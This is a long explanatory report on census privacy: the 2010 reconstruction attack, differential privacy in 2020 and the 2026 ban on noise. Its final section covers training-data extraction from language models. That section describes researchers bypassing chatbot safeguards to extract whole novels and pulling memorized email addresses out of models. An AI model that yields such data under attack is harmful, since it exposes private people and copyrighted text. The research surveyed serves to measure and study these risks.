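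*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) notes that the Bureau's researchers now agree with Francis that inferring a block's majority race is not a breach, and that nobody has shown the original attack to be a meaningful vulnerability. This is a fair assessment of the match rates the Bureau first announced. The later results for unusual residents are much stronger evidence of a leak, though the 95 percent figure applies to only about 1 percent of the population.

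### Does a rebuilt record identify anyone?

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that many reconstructions may fit the same tables, and that each could assign a person a different identity. Muralidhar considered the Bureau's confirmed matches highly suspect unless the Bureau could show that its solution was the only one or that most solutions agreed.

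According to Jarmin and colleagues, the objection rested on one census tract, a larger area made up of blocks, and used 7 race categories where the tables have 63. Its example was a block of 450 people, while the average inhabited block had about 50. The calculation of how far solutions can differ answers the objection for the 70 percent of blocks with only one solution, but not fully for the rest, which hold more than two-thirds of the population. The 95 percent figure for unusual residents excludes those remaining blocks, but the study also covers people who differ from their neighbours in blocks of every kind. About 23.8 million of them lived in blocks of fewer than 100 people, where more than half of the proposed matches were right, at least 32.6 percentage points better than guessing in proportion to the block's mix.

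Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) add, in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, that an agency exaggerates the risk of re-identification if it measures that risk by the quality of a reconstruction. Francis gives the example of a file that records only the sex of thousands of people. Anyone with two totals can rebuild the file perfectly, but it identifies nobody. Abowd and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting matches separately, though Jarmin and colleagues still hold that the reconstruction alone is enough to condemn the 2010 methods.

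Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that older methods could have prevented reconstruction, and that the size of the area for which an agency releases exact counts matters more than the method it uses. The Bureau's results fit the second claim well, since exact totals for very small blocks made the attack possible. But officials need block totals to draw voting districts, so the Bureau could not just publish totals for larger areas instead.

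The dispute is partly about how much harm a leak of race and ethnicity would do. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that census answers are not very sensitive and that voter lists and property records often contain them. Abowd and colleagues reply that they chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that a similar attack might show whether a child is adopted, a couple is of the same sex or a household has more people than its lease allows. They did not test this. Race can be sensitive too. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, recall that officials used census data to find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War, though this did not require reconstruction.

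*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider using the decennial census to reveal a named person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues reply that attackers have little reason to announce a success and that the Bureau generally does not publicly confirm suspected breaches. These points make the lack of documented cases less reassuring, but they are not evidence that any attack took place.

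### Ranking rebuilt records by confidence

Ruggles has also argued that a snoop who realized most of the rebuilt data were wrong would give up. Dick and colleagues looked for a way to tell which records to trust. Their program usually starts from a random set of records and adjusts it until its totals come close to the published ones. Because the process is partly random, each run ends with a somewhat different set. They ran the program repeatedly and ranked the records by how often each one appeared. If each run resembled a fair draw from all the datasets that fit the totals, a record that appeared in most runs would probably be in the real data. They admit that the program does not draw fairly, and offer this reasoning only as intuition.

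The researchers had no access to real census answers, so they tested the method on 50 tracts and 300 blocks from an artificial file that the Bureau had released. They compared it with guesses based on the make-up of the country, state, county or tract. From a random start, the method beat every set of guesses except one drawn from half of the data under attack. When the method started from that same half, it beat those guesses too. For tracts, with the block left out, more than 90 percent of the top-ranked records were right, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct records in the data. The published totals therefore gave the method information that general knowledge of an area did not.

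In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction of Census microdata*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) reran the experiments and counted how many people shared each record. The top-ranked records were the most common ones. If ten people share a record, an attacker has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking the right person. Records that were unique in the data, about 10 percent of the total in the test blocks, did not reach the top of the ranking. Records that rarely appeared across the runs almost never matched real rare records.

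According to Sánchez and colleagues, the Dick team replied that people who share a record can still suffer attribute disclosure. The argument is sound, but the team supported it with an invented example from a different survey and did not test it. The argument also matters less for the census than for a survey that asks about income or health, because the census tables used here add little beyond race and ethnicity, and the most common answer on a block is usually what a guesser would say. An attacker interested in unusual residents would do better to use the Bureau's own check for blocks with only one solution, which needs no ranking.

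## What did differential privacy give the 2020 census, and why is noise now banned?

The Census Bureau chose its privacy protection for the 2020 census while still studying the attack on its 2010 tables. In December 2018, according to The Center Square, it announced that it would replace record swapping with differential privacy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned differential privacy and every other kind of noise from new statistics.

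### The definition, and an attacker at even odds

The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith set out the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It applies to methods of publishing that involve chance, so that the same data could produce different figures on different runs. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a dataset that differ in one person's record, *M* the publishing method and *S* any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

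Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

where ε is epsilon and e is about 2.718. In words, changing one person's record can make no result more than e^ε times as likely. If epsilon is zero, nobody's record has any effect and the figures are useless. As epsilon grows, the figures can be more accurate and the limit protects people less.

A publisher can meet the limit for a single count by adding a random number whose average size is 1/ε. With an ε of 0.5, the published count is off by two people on average. The average error is the same for a hamlet of 30 people as for a city of three million, so noise distorts the figures for small places proportionally more.

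Suppose an attacker knows every answer on a block except one woman's, and thinks it equally likely that she is Hispanic or not. The Bureau then publishes figures with an epsilon of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's new odds that she is Hispanic are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the figures' probability if she is Hispanic to their probability if she is not. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^0.5, or about 1.65. Odds of 1 to 1 can therefore rise to at most 1.65 to 1, so the attacker can be at most 62 percent certain (1.65/2.65).

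If the Bureau published a second set of figures with an epsilon of 0.5, the two epsilons would add up to 1 and the cap would rise to 73 percent. Statisticians therefore speak of a privacy budget, and each new table uses up part of it.

The cap holds no matter what else the attacker knows or later learns, which addresses NIST's concern that a file that is safe today may not be safe once new data sources appear. But it limits only what the woman's own record reveals. An attacker can still guess her ethnicity from her neighbours' answers, much as Francis did with the 2010 tables.

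### A total epsilon of 19.61

States draw voting districts using a census file that counts people by race, ethnicity and voting age. For the 2020 file, the Bureau set epsilon at 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing, a total of 19.61. Its variant of the definition also adds an allowance of one in ten billion to the right-hand side of the formula.

e^19.61 is about 328 million. An attacker who began at even odds could, as far as the guarantee goes, end up more than 99.999999 percent certain. One who began by thinking a fact had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could end up 99.7 percent certain. Taken alone, a limit this loose rules out almost nothing. The Bureau had released test data with a total of 12.2 in April 2021, and raised the figure after data users asked for more accuracy.

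Defenders of the system, including Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, stress that the total describes a worst case, in which an attacker knows everyone else's record and uses every noisy figure at once. Many questions about a person depend on only some of the figures. For example, someone who knows which group of neighbouring blocks a man lives in, and wants to know which block, learns nothing from the state or county counts. Only the block counts help, and the Bureau spent about 4 percent of the budget for people on them. By the usual conversion, that share is an epsilon of about 3, which would let an attacker go from 50 percent confidence to about 95 percent. This limit is much tighter than the total suggests, but still weak.

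The other defence of the 2020 method is a test that Abowd and colleagues ran in their 2023 study of the attack. They applied the method to the 2010 answers and concluded that it protected against attacks based on reconstruction. This is useful evidence about one family of attacks, but differential privacy was supposed to make such tests unnecessary, because a theorem also covers attacks nobody has tried.

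The mathematics does not determine how large epsilon should be. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, argues that Bureau staff long presented the choice as technical when it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. Hart runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit that works on government data, and raised this at a public session with Bureau leaders in August 2026. The point is hard to dispute, and it helps explain why officials outside the Bureau felt entitled to make a different choice.

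### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau's 2020 program, the TopDown Algorithm, worked through six levels of geography: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups, and blocks. At each level it counted people by combinations of race, ethnicity, voting age and type of living quarters, and added a random number to every count. States and block groups received more of the privacy budget than the other levels, so their counts had relatively little noise.

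In 2020, the only totals that stayed exact were the population of each state and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number of each type of group residence, such as dormitories, prisons and nursing homes. In 2010, the Bureau swapped records in a way that left every block's total population and number of adults unchanged. For people who draw districts, losing those two exact figures was the main change.

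Raw noisy counts make poor statistics because some are negative and the counties do not add up to their state. The program corrected this starting at the national level, where it looked for the non-negative whole numbers closest to the noisy counts. It then divided those figures among the states, each state's among its counties, and so on down to the blocks, so that each level added up to the one above. The Bureau made its tables from the resulting file of artificial person records.

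In an invented example, an area has four blocks of 40, 2, 0 and 0 residents, and the steps above have already fixed its total at 42. Noise turns the four counts into 39, 4, −3 and 2. A block can't have −3 residents, so the program raises that count to zero and takes one person from each of the others to keep the total at 42. The published figures are 38, 3, 0 and 1, so the largest block has lost two people and an empty block has gained one.

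This step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the program works only on counts that already contain noise. The guarantee does not cover the exact totals. But the step does bias the counts, because a true count of zero can only go up and, since the totals are fixed, larger counts have to come down. An analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures, as described by The Center Square, found that rural counts tended to rise and urban counts to fall, as expected. America First Legal, a conservative law group, had claimed the reverse.

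### How much did the noise distort?

The best-known criticism was published before the real 2020 figures. In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki, McCartan and colleagues (2021) studied test files that the Bureau had made by running the new system on the 2010 answers. They found that it systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They also concluded that maps drawn from such data would probably break the "one person, one vote" rule as courts now read it, because districts with equal published populations would be unequal in the underlying count.

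The same study found that people's race could still be predicted accurately from their names, addresses and the noisy data. In reply, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) published *Statistical Inference Is Not a Privacy Violation*. They argued that a prediction that works equally well whether or not someone answered the census uses no information from that person's answers. The Bureau's researchers later accepted this argument for guesses about a block's majority race.

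There were several answers to the concerns about accuracy. The test files contained more noise than the final release because they used values of epsilon below the final 19.61. The 2010 figures used for comparison already contained errors from swapping. Errors on single blocks also partly cancel when a mapmaker combines hundreds of them. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) examined reconstructed data for Texas and found evidence that mapmakers could still balance populations and detect racially polarized voting, which matters for enforcing the Voting Rights Act.

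Kenny, McCartan and colleagues revisited the question in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), comparing the 2020 system with the swapping it had replaced. They found that the two were similarly accurate once the program had made the figures consistent. The errors from either method could be large relative to the population of a small place, but they were generally no larger than other errors in the census. For example, the Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census had a net undercount of about 5 percent for Hispanic residents.

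McCartan has since told The Center Square that drawing districts block by block with racial data can magnify the errors from the noise, but that other census errors are larger for whole districts. Ruggles, who thinks the Bureau exaggerated the privacy threat, told the same outlet that it had added so little noise that the data were "virtually unaffected". If so, the noise did little harm to mapmaking but also gave little protection to the people it was meant to hide.

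The damage was clearest in the data for individual blocks. Before the release, the Bureau warned users that some blocks would appear to have children but no adults, and advised them to combine blocks into larger areas.

The noise did not affect how many seats in Congress each state received, because the state totals were exact. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) adds that Alabama sued to block the system before the release, that the case was later dropped, and that states across the country drew their districts from the noisy figures.

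### The ban of June 2026

In 2025 the Bureau expected to take a similar approach to the 2030 census. A working group compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding, synthetic data and three kinds of swapping, against seven criteria such as transparency and the ability to measure risk. It chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee for block populations. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* reports that a senior committee accepted this choice and decided to publish exact state totals, as in 2020. The Bureau has since marked the page as no longer current.

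Under Department of Commerce order DAO 216-26, which took effect on 4 June 2026, any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with department policy. The Census Bureau may suppress a figure only where the law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would largely destroy the figure's accuracy or usefulness. The order also binds the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It does not override any law, so the confidentiality rules of Title 13 still apply.

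The order names no specific techniques, but the Census Bureau counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so it can't return to its 2010 methods either. Hart reports that the Bureau still allows synthetic data for some internal purposes, such as filling in missing answers. According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), it also allows random rounding, in which chance decides whether a count is rounded up or down, though the result looks much like noise to a reader of the table. Hart adds that the Bureau has ruled out random rounding for the 2030 census and will require approval for each other product that uses it.

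Articles and working papers by Bureau staff fall outside the order if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the writers' own. Products already published also stay as they are. For new ones, the effects vary:

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey, one-year figures | The 2025 figures came out on 29 October 2026, about seven weeks later in the year than the 2024 figures were due |
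| American Community Survey, five-year figures | Each new file contains one more year of data without new noise; the first to contain only such years will cover 2025–2029 |
| 2030 census | The Bureau is redesigning its protection and plans a demonstration product for mid-2027 |
| County Business Patterns, which counts firms and jobs by area and industry | The Bureau is looking for an alternative to noise |
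| Workforce data built from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it |
| Main economic indicators | Little change, since most already rely on suppression |

The survey delay caused the most alarm. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the one-year figures because it was still looking for a method that complied with the order. The Census Bureau (2025) had set the previous year's release for 11 September. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations that use census data, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to object to an "indefinite delay". The figures later appeared, and the Census Bureau's *Updates* (2026) lists them for every state and for counties and places of 65,000 people or more, with simpler tables for areas of at least 20,000.

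Smaller places depend on the five-year figures, which go down to groups of blocks. These figures are harder to protect without noise, although four of the five years in the next file predate the order. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards a release in January 2027, the same month as the last set.

Bureau leaders told the August session that the last redistricting file without noise was for 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Jarosz and colleagues take this as a sign that mapmakers should expect less detail in 2030.

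### The case for the order

The Commerce Department's first argument against noise is about accuracy. Its order makes accurate and objective information the "primary objective", and the Bureau's explanation cites concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and trustworthy. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's figures. Eichamer did not reply when asked for examples.

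Trust is a better argument against noise than it may appear. Readers can see when a table groups ages into ten-year bands or leaves a cell blank, but a noisy count looks like any other count, and few people who use one could say how far off it might be. Hart reports that in August, Bureau leaders presented coarsening and suppression as easier for users to see and allow for. The Bureau could have met part of the objection by publishing a margin of error beside every noisy count, but a margin of error needs more explaining than a range or a blank.

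Deliberately altered population counts are also awkward to use for drawing electoral districts, which courts expect to have nearly equal populations. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current White House budget director, wrote in an April 2026 article quoted by The Center Square that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction" and then told states to draw maps from it.

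But the order does not promise exact counts for blocks. Rounding also changes counts, and mapmakers cannot add ranges into an exact total. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told the August session that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed, and that the law still forbids publishing anything that would allow re-identification, including by reconstruction. Exact totals for very small blocks made the 2010 attack possible, so if the Bureau publishes them again, it will have to withhold or merge much other data. The Kenny team's 2024 results also weaken the claim that differential privacy was unusually inaccurate, since swapping, which the order also bans, was about as accurate.

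Michael Hawes, a Bureau statistician who chaired the session, called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Jarosz and colleagues report that several people in the audience accepted this but objected that the department had dictated the method as well as choosing the balance.

### The case against it

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026), a guest post co-signed by other leading researchers, argues that the order will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. According to the post, agencies adopted noise because coarsening and suppression had failed for detailed local and business data. In a county with only a few breweries, for example, an exact count of brewery workers could reveal one firm's size to a rival, while withholding the count leaves someone who wants to open a brewery with no idea of the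 market. The post adds that coarsened totals can also reveal information about individual firms when a reader combines enough of them.

The ban also covers much more than differential privacy, including the swapping the Bureau used in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses and the different kind of noise it has used since 2002 in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which track local employment. In Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, Lars Vilhuber, who helped create the indicators, said that the team had once simulated them using suppression instead of noise, and that only about 10 percent of what is now published would have survived. This is one person's recollection of an old exercise, but no one in the debate has offered anything closer to a measurement.

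Data users worry most about small places. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users, points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people. Schools there plan with counts of children by single year of age, but the Bureau may now be able to provide only five- or ten-year age bands. The association also disputes the order's main premise, because noise is often more accurate than rounding for the same protection. Quinterno (2026), writing as North Carolina's liaison with the Bureau in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, expects the state's local governments to lose data too.

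Accounts of the August session differ on how much data will be lost. Hart came away reassured that the Bureau was not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), working from attendees' notes, reported that officials had confirmed the loss of entire datasets. Hart's account of the general promise is probably more reliable, because Hart was in the room and the reporter seems to have relied on the notes. Still, a product could continue without most of its local tables, which appears to be what data users fear.

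Some opponents of the ban believe its real aim is to learn who is not a citizen. In 2025 the Center for Renewing America complained that, even with a citizenship question on the census, nobody could work out an individual's status "so long as differential privacy is used". Dwork and the co-signatories reply that census law requires this concealment. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the Bureau's move to differential privacy, thinks the Center wants block-level citizenship data without privacy protection. Bureau officials deny a political purpose.

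The order does not mention citizenship, so the evidence for that motive is circumstantial. But Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the White House budget office was reviewing that autumn the addition of a citizenship question to the 2030 census and a cut in data collection on race and ethnicity. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cited the order as a reason for removing race and ethnicity from the form.

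### Courts, Congress and the calendar

The main lawsuit over the 2020 census no longer concerns noise. America First Legal sued in September 2025, and a court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long. When they sued again, they dropped differential privacy and challenged imputation, the Bureau's practice of filling in people it could not count. The court dismissed that version in July, and the plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, where the Department of Justice has asked the justices to uphold the dismissal (*Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*). The administration is therefore defending the use of imputation in the 2020 census after banning noise by order. As of early December 2026, no challenge to the order itself appears to have reached a court.

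Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned the evidence behind the order and whether the department consulted enough experts, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. The department issued the order as an internal directive, which does not require a public comment period.

A later administration could revoke the ban just as easily, as the NPR report notes, and could do so before the 2030 count, but the timetable limits how much that would help. The Bureau planned to settle its major decisions on disclosure avoidance by the end of a dress rehearsal in 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. By then the Bureau will probably have designed and rehearsed a system without noise, and the census will be about a year away.

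## How much of their training data can language models be made to repeat?

Agencies apply coarsening and noise to a file before publishing it. Afterwards anyone can copy the file, including companies that collect text to train language models. How much this adds to the risk depends partly on how much of its training data a model can reproduce. Researchers have measured this since 2021, and for email addresses their results range from almost none to more than a third of those tested.

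### From GPT-2 to a deployed chatbot

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would repeat passages from its training data. They had the model generate a large amount of text, then used statistical tests to pick out passages that probably came from its corpus (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*). According to Xiong and colleagues, the attack recovered hundreds of memorized passages. Many researchers had once assumed that a model trained on a huge corpus would retain very little of it word for word.

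In a second study, Carlini's group gave models the beginning of a passage from the training data and counted how often they continued it exactly. Model size and repetition had the effects already described, and models also continued more passages exactly when given a longer beginning. Each doubling in model size added roughly the same amount of memorized text.

These experiments used models that simply continue a text. Companies train chatbots further to answer questions and refuse some requests, and chatbots rarely repeat their training data in ordinary use. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT go back to continuing text. Xiong and colleagues report that it then produced memorized text up to 150 times as often as it did for typical users. The further training had made ChatGPT less likely to output memorized text but had not removed that text from the model.

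### Whole books

The largest extractions so far are of novels. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book each produced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. At best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 percent, Grok 3 70.3 percent and GPT-4.1 4.0 percent. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok produced the text without this.

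Ahmed and colleagues caution that they used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text. They warned the companies 90 days before publishing, and the method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

A famous novel is a poor guide to what a model retains about a private person, because the web contains many copies of the novel and many quotations from it. But the experiment shows that a commercial model can retain very long texts almost intact, and that its safeguards may not stop someone from extracting them.

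### When a match is evidence

A model can produce a sentence from its corpus without having memorized it if the prompt contains the sentence or the words are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose corpus is public. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from articles dated after the model's training ended, and asked the model to complete each one.

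When the missing ending was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54 percent of the passages from its corpus and about 1.84 percent of the newer ones, which it could not have memorized. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions therefore did not show memorization. With endings of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim an extraction.

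*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of some books after extra training on other books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the measure counted matches as short as five words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that often reused the books' own phrases, and the models generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, were real extractions. The objection to the percentages is convincing because there was no comparison with unseen books to show how many matches would occur without memorization.

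An email address is only a few tokens long, so no experiment on personal details can meet the 50-token standard. Researchers have to rule out luck and guessing in other ways, and they disagree about how.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Most experiments on personal details use open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, research papers, computer code and other text. Because the Pile is public, researchers can check whether it contained a given detail. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that it contains 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. They checked a sample of detected items by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They then gave six Pythia models the text that came before each of the 483 items.

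The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, has 6.9 billion weights and completed 13.6 percent of the 483 items exactly. The smallest, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7 percent. The largest model completed about 20 percent of the email addresses, 14 percent of the IP addresses and 3 to 5 percent of the phone numbers.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues sent GPT-J-6B, another model trained on the Pile, 5,000 nearly empty prompts that contained no text from real documents. Averaged over three runs, its replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, about half a million messages that a US energy regulator made public while investigating the company. When the prompts used the opening words of real emails, the number was only slightly higher, at 413.

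*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for models trained on a multilingual web corpus. The largest, mGPT3-13B, completed 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. The table compares these studies with two others. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) gave Pythia-6.9B 32 tries at each detail, and *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models alongside older ones.

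| Study | Model | Details tested | Text supplied | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 483 emails, phone numbers and IP addresses | Up to 80 preceding tokens | 13.6% |
| Maricato | Pythia-6.9B | 500 emails and phone numbers | Preceding text, 32 tries | 16.6%, excluding those the model also gave after unrelated text |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | 4,695 emails | 200 preceding tokens | 15.5% |
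| Nazare and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | The same 4,695 emails | 200 preceding tokens | 7.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT3-13B | About 49,000 emails in 32 languages | 100 preceding tokens | 1.1% |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | 86,689 Enron emails | None from any real email, 5,000 prompts | 374 addresses, or 0.4% |

### Why the figures differ

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. The 13.6 percent is a share of details whose surrounding text the researchers already had. Someone who knew nothing about any of the people extracted the 374 addresses, getting about one new address for every 13 prompts. Those addresses make up 0.4 percent of the 86,689 in the corpus.

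Larger models in the Pythia family gave up more real addresses. These models learned from the same text in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. Makhlouf and colleagues got an average of 1, 6, 88 and 263 real addresses from Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. But neither size nor prompt length can explain the low figure from Luo and colleagues, because mGPT3-13B is nearly twice as large as Pythia-6.9B, and Luo and colleagues supplied more text than Subramani and colleagues did.

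The corpus and the choice of examples are more likely causes. The Pile contains a lot of code and email, where the same address may appear in many files or at the bottom of every message. Maricato found that Pythia-6.9B reproduced identifiers in 35.8 percent of documents when the preceding text was code or something similar, but in only 12.1 percent when it was prose. Luo and colleagues used web pages and kept only passages that contained one person's name, an email address and a phone number in international format. Because the studies differed in all of these ways at once, their results can't be used to determine how much each one contributed.

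How often text occurs in the training data has the clearest effect on whether models repeat it. Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the Enron addresses by how often each occurred in the corpus, then counted the ones that any of their seven models produced in any of 63 runs. The models produced three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (about 1 in 600) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (26.9 percent). The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply.

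Models also leak less when the prompt departs from the original wording. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the text before each email address in English, the models leaked only a quarter to a third as many addresses as they did with the exact text. With close translations into French, Italian, Spanish or German, the multilingual models still leaked 42 to 69 percent as many. Someone who has the original page can therefore extract much more than someone who knows roughly what it said. But someone who has the page can often read the address there, so the rates obtained with exact text overstate what most attackers would gain.

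### Memorized or guessed?

Suppose a web page introduces an invented person, Ana Petrov, and then gives her email address. A model that has never seen the page could reasonably guess ana.petrov@example.com from her name. Luo and colleagues argue that guesses like this account for most reported leaks. They measured how much of each address or number already appeared in the prompt by finding the longest run of characters the two shared.

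The email addresses that mGPT3-13B completed overlapped with the prompt by 90 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for those it missed. When the prompt contained less than half of the address, the success rate was close to zero in all 32 languages. Most of the phone numbers it completed followed text that already contained nearly all the digits, such as a fax number that differed only at the end. Given just a name, the model produced the right email address in 0.06 percent of attempts, and about four in five of those addresses were at Gmail. With strong enough hints, it could also complete addresses that were not in its corpus.

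This is good evidence that raw success rates exaggerate memorization, but the test also discards some real cases. Many email addresses contain the owner's name, so excluding those that resemble the prompt also excludes many that a model may have memorized. The near-zero rate is better read as a lower limit on memorization.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used a narrower method to remove guessable cases. They dropped Enron employees whose email addresses followed one of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname. They picked 200 of the remaining employees and added 100 invented ones with made-up addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, gave the right address for 15.5 percent of the real people within the allowed number of tries. The models never produced an invented employee's address.

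The comparison is imperfect because the invented addresses included arbitrary numbers, which made them harder to guess than the real ones. Even so, guessing is unlikely to explain 31 correct addresses out of 200 after the usual patterns are removed. The effect of repetition in the Makhlouf results also points to memorization, since guesses based on someone's name should not become 160 times more successful because the corpus contains more copies of the address.

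Maricato's control discards an address if the model also gives it after unrelated text. This removes very common strings and lowers the rate for emails from 26.7 to 21.3 percent. It does not remove guesses based on a name in the correct text, so the objection from Luo and colleagues still applies to the 21.3 percent. The paraphrasing experiment partly answers this objection. A paraphrase would normally keep the person's name, which is the main basis for a guess, yet most of the leaks disappeared.

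These results suggest that models memorize some addresses, mainly those that occur many times, and that a large but unknown share of the published successes were guesses. This matters for assigning blame because an attacker could guess a predictable address without a model, but may be able to get a memorized one only because a company trained on text that contained it.

Further training can also make a model repeat more of what it has already memorized. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded their models for correctly answering 1,052 factual questions, none of which involved email addresses. The share of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 gave then rose from 15.5 to 37.0 percent, and the share from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.5 to 5.0 percent. DeepSeek refused requests exactly as often as before. A company that tests for leaks and then continues training could therefore release a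 model that leaks much more than its tests suggested, even if the model refuses requests just as often.

### A low average over a million records

In a hypothetical corpus containing the email addresses of a million people, 990,000 addresses appear once and the other 10,000 appear 50 times or more, perhaps in signatures that other people keep quoting. At the rates Makhlouf and colleagues found, models would produce about 1,650 of the addresses that appear once (990,000 ÷ 600) and 2,690 of the repeated ones (10,000 × 0.269).

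The average chance of exposure is only 0.43 percent, but that amounts to about 4,340 exposed people. More than 60 percent of them come from the 1 percent whose addresses were repeated in the training data, and each person in that group has a better than one-in-four chance of exposure. People can't tell from the average which group they are in, and most have no way to find out how often their address occurs in a company's corpus.

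The rates come from 315,000 outputs by seven fairly small models, so they overstate what a single short session with one of those models would produce. But an attacker can keep trying. If the chance of getting a particular address is *p* on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt becomes about 63 percent over 1,000 attempts.

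Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had, by their test, memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the novel was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages had a probability of around 10^−21. At a thousand attempts a second, producing one of those would on average take longer than the age of the universe.

### Real addresses among invented ones

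GPT-J-6B produced the 374 real addresses along with 4,589 other strings that looked like email addresses. Only 7.5 percent of what an attacker would have collected matched the Enron emails, though a few of the other strings may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the training data. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B, only 27 of 1,632 address-like strings were real. The earlier researchers had reported 245 extracted addresses without checking them in this way.

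Makhlouf and colleagues could separate the two kinds because they had the corpus, which someone attacking a commercial model usually lacks. The probability that a model assigns to an address is little help, because Luo and colleagues found that it rose with the hints in the prompt in much the same way for addresses inside and outside the corpus. An attacker could search the web for each address, but if the search finds it next to the person's name, the model has added very little.

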